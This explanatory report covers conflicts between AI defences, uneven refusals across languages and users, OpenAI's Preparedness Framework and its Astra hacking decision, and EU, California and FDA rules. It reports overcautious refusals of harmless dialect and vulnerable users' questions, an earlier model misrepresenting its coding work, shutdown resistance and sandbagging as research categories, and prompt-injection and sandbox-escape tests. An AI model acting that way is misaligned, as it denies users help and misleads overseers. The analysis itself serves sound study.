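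Defences can also interfere with each other directly. Some developers prove ownership of a model by planting a harmless backdoor in it as a watermark. Adversarial training tends to suppress backdoors, so it can erase the watermark. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) propose a quick check based on this kind of reasoning, which predicts a conflict if the later defence removes something the earlier one relies on or overrides its changes. On 30 untried combinations, the check had a balanced accuracy of 86 percent, meaning the average of its accuracy on combinations that work and on those that don't. The simpler rule of applying the two defences at different stages of development scored only 36 percent.

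For language models, the evidence is newer and less clear-cut. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of defences, one after the other, to six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness gave 144 ordered combinations across the models. In 57 of these, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the protection from the first.

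Adversarial training after a fairness fix was the clearest case. It undid between 19 and 72 percent of the fairness gain in each of the 12 combinations. For example, if the fix had cut a bias score from 0.30 to 0.20, undoing 60 percent of the gain would raise it to 0.26. The reverse order often worked better. When the researchers applied Unbias, one of the fairness fixes, after adversarial training, only one of the six models lost a large share of its safety gain.

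Many of the 57 conflicts were small. One undid only 0.04 percent of the earlier gain. In 31 cases the loss was more than a tenth, and 12 of those were the combinations of a fairness fix with later adversarial training. The researchers trained each combination only once, so a second attempt might change some of the smaller results. They measured fairness by whether a model preferred stereotyped sentences, which may not predict how it would treat job applicants.

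*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, tested single defences by comparing 32 defended models with their undefended versions. Of 166 comparisons on risks that the defence was not meant to address, 83 showed a clear increase in risk, 45 a clear decrease and 38 neither. Fairness defences were especially likely to worsen privacy, doing so in 14 of 17 comparisons. Privacy defences worsened fairness in five comparisons and improved it in six.

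To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, the researchers picked four cases in which a defence had raised another risk, and trained the original models on ordinary maths problems instead. That other risk rose much less, or fell. They repeated each comparison five times using the same trained models, so the repetitions don't show what would happen if someone applied the defence again from scratch.

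Weak tests can miss these side effects. One model, trained to forget harmful knowledge, did no worse than the original model when testers asked it directly for private information. But it leaked 60 percent more than the original when they used a technique for extracting email addresses from its training data. A company that tests a new safety measure with a few direct questions about privacy could easily conclude that the measure had no side effects.

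### Declining to answer

A model that answers only when it is confident will state fewer falsehoods, but it will also withhold some correct answers. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions and is 95 percent sure of its answer to 600 of them, 70 percent sure of 250 and 30 percent sure of 150. Suppose also that these estimates are accurate.

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
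| Always | 790 | 210 | 0 |
| If at least 50% sure | 745 | 105 | 150 |
| If at least 90% sure | 570 | 30 | 400 |

The first step avoids 105 wrong answers and loses only 45 right ones. Going from 50 to 90 percent avoids another 75 wrong answers but loses 175 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a missing right answer, as it might for drug doses but probably not for film trivia.

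The same threshold can also affect groups differently. If a model was trained on little text in a language, its confidence may reach 90 percent on only 200 of 1,000 questions, and speakers of that language would get no answer to the other 800.

An older experiment suggests that models may also withhold answers because of who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11 percent of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and weak English, compared with 3.61 percent without a biography. In one such refusal, it wrote that the question seemed outside the user's experience in a small village, although it answered the same questions for others. GPT-4 hardly ever refused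 anyone. The biographies were close to caricatures, and all three models tested are now obsolete.

Most evidence on recent models concerns refusals for safety reasons, not for lack of confidence. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 models on standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic. Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse, refused to explain everyday Iraqi words such as *khosh* ("good") and *hassa* ("now"). Anthropic's system classed these questions as a cybersecurity risk. The model refused 12 percent of the questions on understanding the dialect and none in standard Arabic. The other 26 models, including two from Anthropic without the extra safeguards, refused no questions.

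The model refused only seven questions, but it refused the same seven in three separate runs. Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that the safeguards treat unfamiliar dialect as suspicious. The model would have had a perfect score if it had been tested only in standard Arabic.

Only some models refuse unevenly across languages, and some of these gaps have nearly disappeared. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused about 16 times in 3,600 answers, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about twice, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Refusal rates are much higher on sensitive tasks. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model, when asked to rewrite hateful sentences in harmless language, refused more than 40 percent of the Spanish sentences, while another refused 0.44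 percent of the Chinese ones. The sentences came from different collections, so language may not explain the whole difference.

Political topics show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about political figures most often in Russian, while Claude and GPT models refused more often in Chinese.

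Too few refusals can be unfair as well. Four open models in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) refused harmful requests far less often in Somali than in English, so Somali speakers had less protection. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were also more likely to produce harmful content about some nationalities and religions than about others.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black. The same models refused less often when the instruction was in African American English, but their answers then contained more negative content. A developer who lowered the refusal rate for everyone might therefore help users who say they are Black but expose users who write in African American English to more negative content.

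### When several properties improve together

A more accurate model can ease even the conflict between definitions of fairness. If 95 percent of the insurer's flags were correct instead of 80 percent, and the detector still caught 80 percent of frauds, the false alarm rates would fall to about 4 percent in group 1 and 1 percent in group 2. Honest customers in group 1 would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group 2, but the gap between the two rates would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 3.

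Changing what the model predicts can also help. Suppose the insurer discovers that its definition of fraud wrongly included honest mistakes, most of them in group 1, and left out exaggerated claims, most of them in group 2. Under a corrected definition, the true fraud rates are 30 percent in group 1 and 25 percent in group 2. With the original 80 percent figures, the false alarm rates would be 8.6 and 6.7 percent. The insurer should correct the definition because the old one was wrong, not to make the groups look alike, which would hide any real difference between them.

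More data from small groups eases the conflict with privacy. If the hospital had records for 1,000 patients in its smaller group instead of 100, the same noise would shift the estimated response rate by 1 point instead of 10. Better models also ease the conflict between avoiding hallucination and being useful, because a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer to decline, as the past year's rise in scores on Artificial Analysis's recall test suggests.

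Careful training can reduce some conflicts between defences. In *Defenses at Odds*, researchers looked for the internal changes that had made the first defence work, then penalised reversing them while training the second. In six conflicting combinations, this preserved more of the first defence's benefit while the second still worked. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, freezing selected parts of the model during training offset between 35 and 196 percent of the unwanted increase in risk in five cases. A figure above 100 percent means the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. Both teams chose the cases they tried to fix. All the models were small, so a frontier model developer would have to test whether these methods work at that scale.

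Some conflicts will remain after all this. NIST says that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to choose openly and justify their choice. The insurer can calculate that cutting group 1's false alarm rate to 5 percent, with flags as reliable as before, would spare 75 honest customers an accusation and let 300 more frauds through. It can't determine whether that is a good exchange through further calculations about the detector.

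## Which risks do AI developers put first, and by what criteria?

OpenAI applies its strictest safety procedures to three kinds of AI capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It has also tested models for hallucination and bias, but its framework for severe risks doesn't set a level of hallucination or bias that would require the company to add safeguards or delay a release.

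OpenAI sets out its rules in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). In a safety framework like this, a developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Developers borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI took its selection criteria partly from Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to Anthropic's.

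### Five tests for a place on the list

OpenAI "tracks" a capability, which means measuring it in each major new model and preparing safeguards in advance, if the resulting risk is:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
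- Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once the event has happened.

A risk has to pass all five tests. Extreme severity can't make up for a failure on another test, as it could if OpenAI multiplied scores together. Applying the definitions to four failures gives roughly these results:

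| | Hallucination | Biased output | Data poisoning | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, indirectly |
| Severe | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Net new | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Sometimes | Rarely | Possibly | Yes |

OpenAI needs a measure that tracks severe harm. Although hallucination is easy to measure, a model's score on factual recall is little help in predicting whether thousands of people will die. The framework also suits hallucination badly because its safeguards apply when a model becomes more capable, whereas hallucination is mostly a lack of capability.

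Biased output fails mainly on OpenAI's severity criterion, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage but not lost rights. The harm isn't net new either, since human recruiters also favoured White names in the earlier experiment at large American companies.

Poisoning comes closer to meeting the criteria. A backdoor in a model that helps run a power grid might do severe damage immediately. But a tester would have to guess the trigger, so ordinary tests don't closely track the danger. Whether the harm is net new depends on how one describes it, because saboteurs could already hide malicious code in software in 2021.

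Help with biological weapons meets all five criteria, although OpenAI measures it indirectly. The company's routine tests cover five stages, from devising a weapon to releasing it, and check whether a model can supply useful information or order materials online. They don't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, but OpenAI can add laboratory studies when it wants stronger evidence.

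Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a severe risk that doesn't meet the measurability criterion. OpenAI removed them from its tracked list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information, and partly because anyone building one would still need fissile material and special equipment. They are now one of five "research categories", for which OpenAI is developing better tests but sets no High or Critical threshold. The other four cover models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves and resist shutdown, deliberately underperform in tests, or undermine their own safeguards.

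### Persuasion leaves the list and manipulation returns

OpenAI also tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. It had rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk and released it, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and because it believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

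Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would no longer assess models before release for their power to manipulate people. It would instead rely on written rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release.

Critics thought this was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people in authoritarian states (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, pointed out that language models are becoming more persuasive.

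An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found some evidence that persuasion can be beneficial: chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. But hacking skill can be beneficial too, because defenders need it, and OpenAI still tracks that, so the difficulty of testing is the better argument.

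In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions about the most serious risks.

OpenAI divides the first three into tiers of capability. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach there "exploratory", and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It treated persuasion in much the same way after removing it from the tracked list. Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

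The second framework also has a far lower bar for severity. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The first framework's "thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, or 40 times as many, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least 200 times as much money. But because the second framework requires the harm to come from a single incident, a medical chatbot whose errors killed 60 patients in 60 different hospitals might not count.

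### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical threshold introduces a new way with no ready precedent.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
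| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or runs novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

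At the High level, OpenAI requires tighter security during development and, for weapons and hacking, safeguards against misuse before an outside release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development and promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

To estimate what a determined attacker could get from a model, testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better technique. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or their appointee can accept or reject the advice, and the board can reverse the decision.

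### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Its earlier models had reached only the lower High level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra worked as an agent.

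Three and a half weeks later, the company had stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a separate exercise led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. It released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

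The new safeguards delayed other work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

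The threshold only partly explains these changes. OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and cited both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. A company might have done less in response to a worrying test score alone.

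The episode also exposed a gap in the 2025 framework, which sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work. Some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. OpenAI could argue that this complied with its promise to halt, since it had specified those controls by then, but outsiders have no Critical standard to check them against.

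The safeguards also have side effects. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Prioritizing the risk of hacking therefore makes the product somewhat less reliable for ordinary users.

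### Where everyday failures go instead

OpenAI reports on everyday failures mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany new models and describe their tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on hallucination, prompt injection, health advice and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). It also includes results on how the model treats teenagers.

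To measure hallucination, OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and counted how often Astra made any error or repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a sensible way to check whether a product has improved, but the questions, like those in Artificial Analysis's recall test, were too difficult to show the error rate in everyday use.

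In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23 percent for Sol. The security company Gray Swan tried up to 15 attacks in each of its scenarios and estimated that at least one would succeed against Astra 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for Sol. At the 0.21 percent success rate in OpenAI's tests, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3 percent of the time, so Gray Swan's higher figure probably reflects harder attacks as well as repeated attempts.

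These tests have no fixed limit. OpenAI mostly compares Astra with earlier models, and a worse hallucination score would not cross any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The company might still delay a release to fix the problem, but it has not promised to do so in the framework.

Bias gets less prominence. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for fairness and bias in 2025. But the company's public page of safety results had sections only for harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. None of the four covers whether a model would treat two equally qualified job applicants differently.

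System cards can also leave out details that readers need. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

The evidence on how OpenAI divides its research effort is indirect. The Astra card has about one page on hallucination, about 23 on alignment and about 28 on monitoring the model's reasoning, but page counts are a poor guide to effort because a new danger takes more explaining than a familiar one. Some research also addresses both kinds of danger. Alignment research aims partly to prevent loss of control, but the card's alignment section also reports that Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks about four times as often as Astra, and a false report that a program works is an everyday problem for customers.

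Staffing would be better evidence of a developer's priorities than its published rules, but the facts about OpenAI's staffing are in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. A company can evidently put catastrophic risks first in its published rules while outsiders remain unsure who is working on them.

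### Are the criteria too narrow?

Coggins and colleagues compared the Preparedness Framework with the list of 24 risk categories that the panel of 272 experts also used. They concluded that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of these categories. The framework calls for some evaluation in three categories, some research in another three, and neither in the remaining 18. Even under weapons and cyberattacks, it leaves out autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives.

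The comparison with the experts' top five risks is more informative than the total. OpenAI evaluates some of the risks under dangerous capabilities and some under weapons and cyberattacks. Coggins and colleagues credit it with some research on competitive dynamics, but they are referring to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The framework includes neither evaluation nor research on power centralisation or false information.

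The study covers only one document, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for other failures elsewhere. Their finding that the framework "demands" no evaluation at all is also weaker than it sounds, because they base it on the framework being only a PDF file and on the chief executive's ability to bypass it. The first reason would apply to any company's voluntary policy, so the second is the more useful criticism.

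OpenAI defends a short list by arguing that a high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. The Astra case partly supports this. Dealing with one capability took new tests, outside experts, isolated computer systems and expensive monitoring, and no company could do the same for 24 risks at once.

OpenAI also defended its treatment of persuasion by arguing that some harms need action by other people. Lawmakers and social media companies can do things about propaganda that OpenAI can't. The argument is much weaker for hallucination, because a hospital can check a model's answers but can't retrain the model. Customers have a reason to complain about false answers and can switch to a competitor, but job applicants can't switch away from a biased model that an employer has chosen, and most will never know about the bias. Leaving bias to the market therefore gives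 the people it harms very little influence.

Requiring risks to be measurable favours those that are easy to test. Coggins and colleagues object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, new or immediate in its effects. OpenAI could reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and that the research categories exist to produce better tests. But on 7 August the company took precautions because it could not rule out a danger. It could do the same for a severe risk that has no good test, so poor measurement justifies handling a risk differently but doesn't justify leaving it off the list.

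The "net new" test covers some old harms that AI makes more common, because a harm also counts as new if nobody could previously have caused it at the same scale or cost. The High threshold for hacking, for example, is partly about a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Fraud is kept off the list more by the severity test than by the "net new" test. If AI raised worldwide losses from scams by $50 billion a year, the extra damage would be enormous, but still well short of hundreds of billions in any one year.

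Requiring harm to be immediate or irremediable is better justified. A company can often correct a slowly building harm after release, but nobody can recall a virus. But the company can correct the harm only if somebody is looking for it. A bank will soon notice a fraud detector that flags every customer, while a small gap between groups in hiring decisions could go unnoticed for years.

Another objection is that OpenAI can lower its standards under competitive pressure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI says that before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that a rival had released a dangerous system, announce the change publicly and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to stay more protective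 than the rival. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them.

The criteria also apply only to models the framework covers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised that practice and warned that it would be troubling if companies deprioritised risks just as AI systems approached them. In 2026, OpenAI instead tightened its controls on hacking as Astra approached the threshold. It removed the threshold for persuasion in advance, so no later model could cross it.

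## How do laws and regulators decide which AI risks come first?

OpenAI could remove persuasion from its list of risks without outside approval, but governments usually need a vote to change theirs. Governments also draw up their lists in different ways. The EU's AI Act ranks systems mostly by what people use them for, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter rules than a spam filter. California's law on frontier models and a newer part of the EU's law apply to the most capable models, regardless of how they are used. Some sector regulators instead consider how heavily a decision depends on AI and what a wrong decision would do.

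### The EU's tiers of use

The AI Act bans a few uses, such as "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk uses are legal, but a system must meet detailed requirements before anyone can sell it. These uses include AI in products already covered by safety law, such as toys and medical devices, and standalone uses such as hiring, detecting exam fraud and predicting crime. A lighter tier covers chatbots and image generators, whose makers mostly must disclose that people are dealing with AI. General-purpose models fit none of these tiers because they have no single use. The Act's first draft left them out, and lawmakers added rules for them after generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

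The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without a new law, on two conditions. The use must belong to one of the list's eight areas, such as employment, education or policing. Its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the eleven criteria for judging this risk.

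Suppose landlords across a city start using AI to choose tenants, and the Commission considers adding this use to the high-risk list under access to essential services. Several criteria favour adding it. People need somewhere to live and can't opt out if every letting agency uses the software. Landlords have more power than applicants. The software may put one ethnic group at a disadvantage, and under Article 7 the Commission can't treat harm to fundamental rights as easy to reverse. The case is weaker if a human agent can easily override the software, or if existing law already gives rejected applicants an effective remedy (a right to claim damages doesn't count). The Commission also has to consider benefits, such as quicker decisions.

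The Article 7 test is more flexible than OpenAI's, in which a risk has to meet every criterion. It also avoids a problem with the survey of 272 experts, because discrimination counts as a harm to rights and nobody has to convert it into deaths or dollars. But Article 7 doesn't weight the criteria or specify which of the listed uses a new one has to match, so two careful officials could apply the test to tenant screening and disagree.

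The eight areas are a firmer limit. A companion chatbot that made lonely teenagers dependent on it might look risky by nearly every criterion, but it belongs to none of the areas, so the Commission couldn't add it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to amend the Act.

### What a high-risk system has to get right

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks and designs them out where possible, then adds controls, then informs and trains users. ISO/IEC's guide puts these measures in much the same order. The residual risk from each hazard, and from all of them together, must be acceptable. But the Act gives no figure for "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge whether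 the risk meets that standard. If a hiring tool's call rate is two percentage points lower for Black applicants than for identical White ones, Article 9 alone doesn't determine whether the company can sell it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers failures with and without an attacker. It requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a passage from it that names data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and attacks on ready-made components used in training.

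Researchers often use "robustness" for a model's resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the EU AI Act uses it for resistance to errors and faults and covers attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies legal problems in both Article 15 and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. Developers also face a practical difficulty because adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks, can make it less accurate. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of both accuracy and security but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

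A hallucination would count as inaccuracy only in a high-risk system. The high-risk list includes legal research tools for judges but not the same tools sold to lawyers, although most of the invented cases that reach courts come from lawyers and people representing themselves.

Providers of high-risk systems also have to look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination, and correct them. Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects closely. In 2026 lawmakers widened an exception so that the makers and users of other AI systems can also process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. But the exception creates no duty to test for bias, as the law firm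 Cuatrecasas points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

### What lawmakers postponed and what they added

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU published on 24 July 2026, changed the timetable:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
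| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

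The rules for standalone systems were due in August 2026 and will arrive 16 months late. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. They did not argue that discrimination had become less important.

The high-risk rules may not apply to some systems until much later. If a hiring tool is lawfully on sale before 2 December 2027, the rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Until then, Cuatrecasas explains, the company can keep selling new copies. A developer that discovers a gap between groups in the tool's results in 2028 would therefore have a reason to avoid a thorough redesign, which could bring the tool under the high-risk rules. Discrimination law would apply whether or not the developer redesigned the tool.

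In the same negotiations, lawmakers added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. Companies may no longer sell AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless they have reasonable safeguards. The EU acted on this harm to fundamental rights within months while postponing its rules on another.

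### Ranking by what a model can do

The EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models apply whatever the use. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four systemic risks that every company following the code has to assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
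- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company also has to consider other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through products built on the model. The company also considers how fast the harm would develop, whether anyone could reverse it and whether it could set off other disasters.

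Discrimination and false content are among the examples companies have to consider at this stage. But the code treats hallucination and discriminatory bias as tendencies of a model that may contribute to a systemic risk, and neither is likely to qualify as a systemic risk by itself. Weak models hallucinate too, and GPT-3.5-turbo was already treating applicants differently based on their names in 2023, so a company could easily argue that these failures aren't specific to frontier models.

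Data poisoning appears in the code mostly as a security problem. Companies check their training data for signs of tampering as part of protecting against sabotage by insiders. Attacks on a finished model matter because they can defeat its safeguards, which have to withstand jailbreaks.

For each of the four specified risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The company decides where to set the tiers, and the code does not define them by a number of deaths or a loss in euros. Companies may use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the four. Manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI's published framework for complying with EU law has no tiers for it. This may be an early test of how strictly the AI Office interprets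 the rules.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents rank harms in a different order. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights. This order makes sense as a ranking of urgency because a security breach can spread to new victims while officials wait, even though a death is presumably worse than most breaches.

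California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The harm has to come from a single incident, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill (2025). An earlier draft analysed by the committee set the threshold at 100 people.

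The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both one of these behaviours and the scale of harm, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the behaviours alongside the casualty figure as if any one of them were enough.

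If a hallucinated dose got into a hospital's drug guide and killed 70 patients, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the case would still fall outside the definition because the model did none of the things it lists. Biased hiring decisions also fall outside it, and California's lawmakers have treated the software behind such decisions as a separate problem. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes that software as relatively simple and prone to different failures.

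The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Computing power is fairly easy to check, but a developer that learns to train more efficiently can get the same capabilities with less of it. Lawmakers foresaw part of this problem and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

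A company that passes the threshold can still decide for itself whether to release its model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion therefore determine what a developer has to assess and disclose.

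### Scoring by consequence and reliance

A sector regulator can be more specific, because it knows which decisions people in its field make. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Under the guidance, a model's risk depends on the consequence of a wrong decision and on the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with other evidence.

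Suppose a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use AI to choose which patients can safely go home after a dose. If nothing else informs the choice, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works. If the company instead uses AI to check whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, and staff also test a sample from every batch, the risk is lower. A wrong amount could still hurt somebody, but the company relies less on the model.

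This score leaves out likelihood, which most of the methods described earlier depend on. That is reasonable because the FDA uses the score to decide how much testing a company should do, and the testing then shows how often the model fails. The approach can also treat hallucination and bias together, since each matters to the extent that it leads to a wrong decision. Attacks are harder to include because neither scale measures how easily somebody could tamper with the model or what they would gain.

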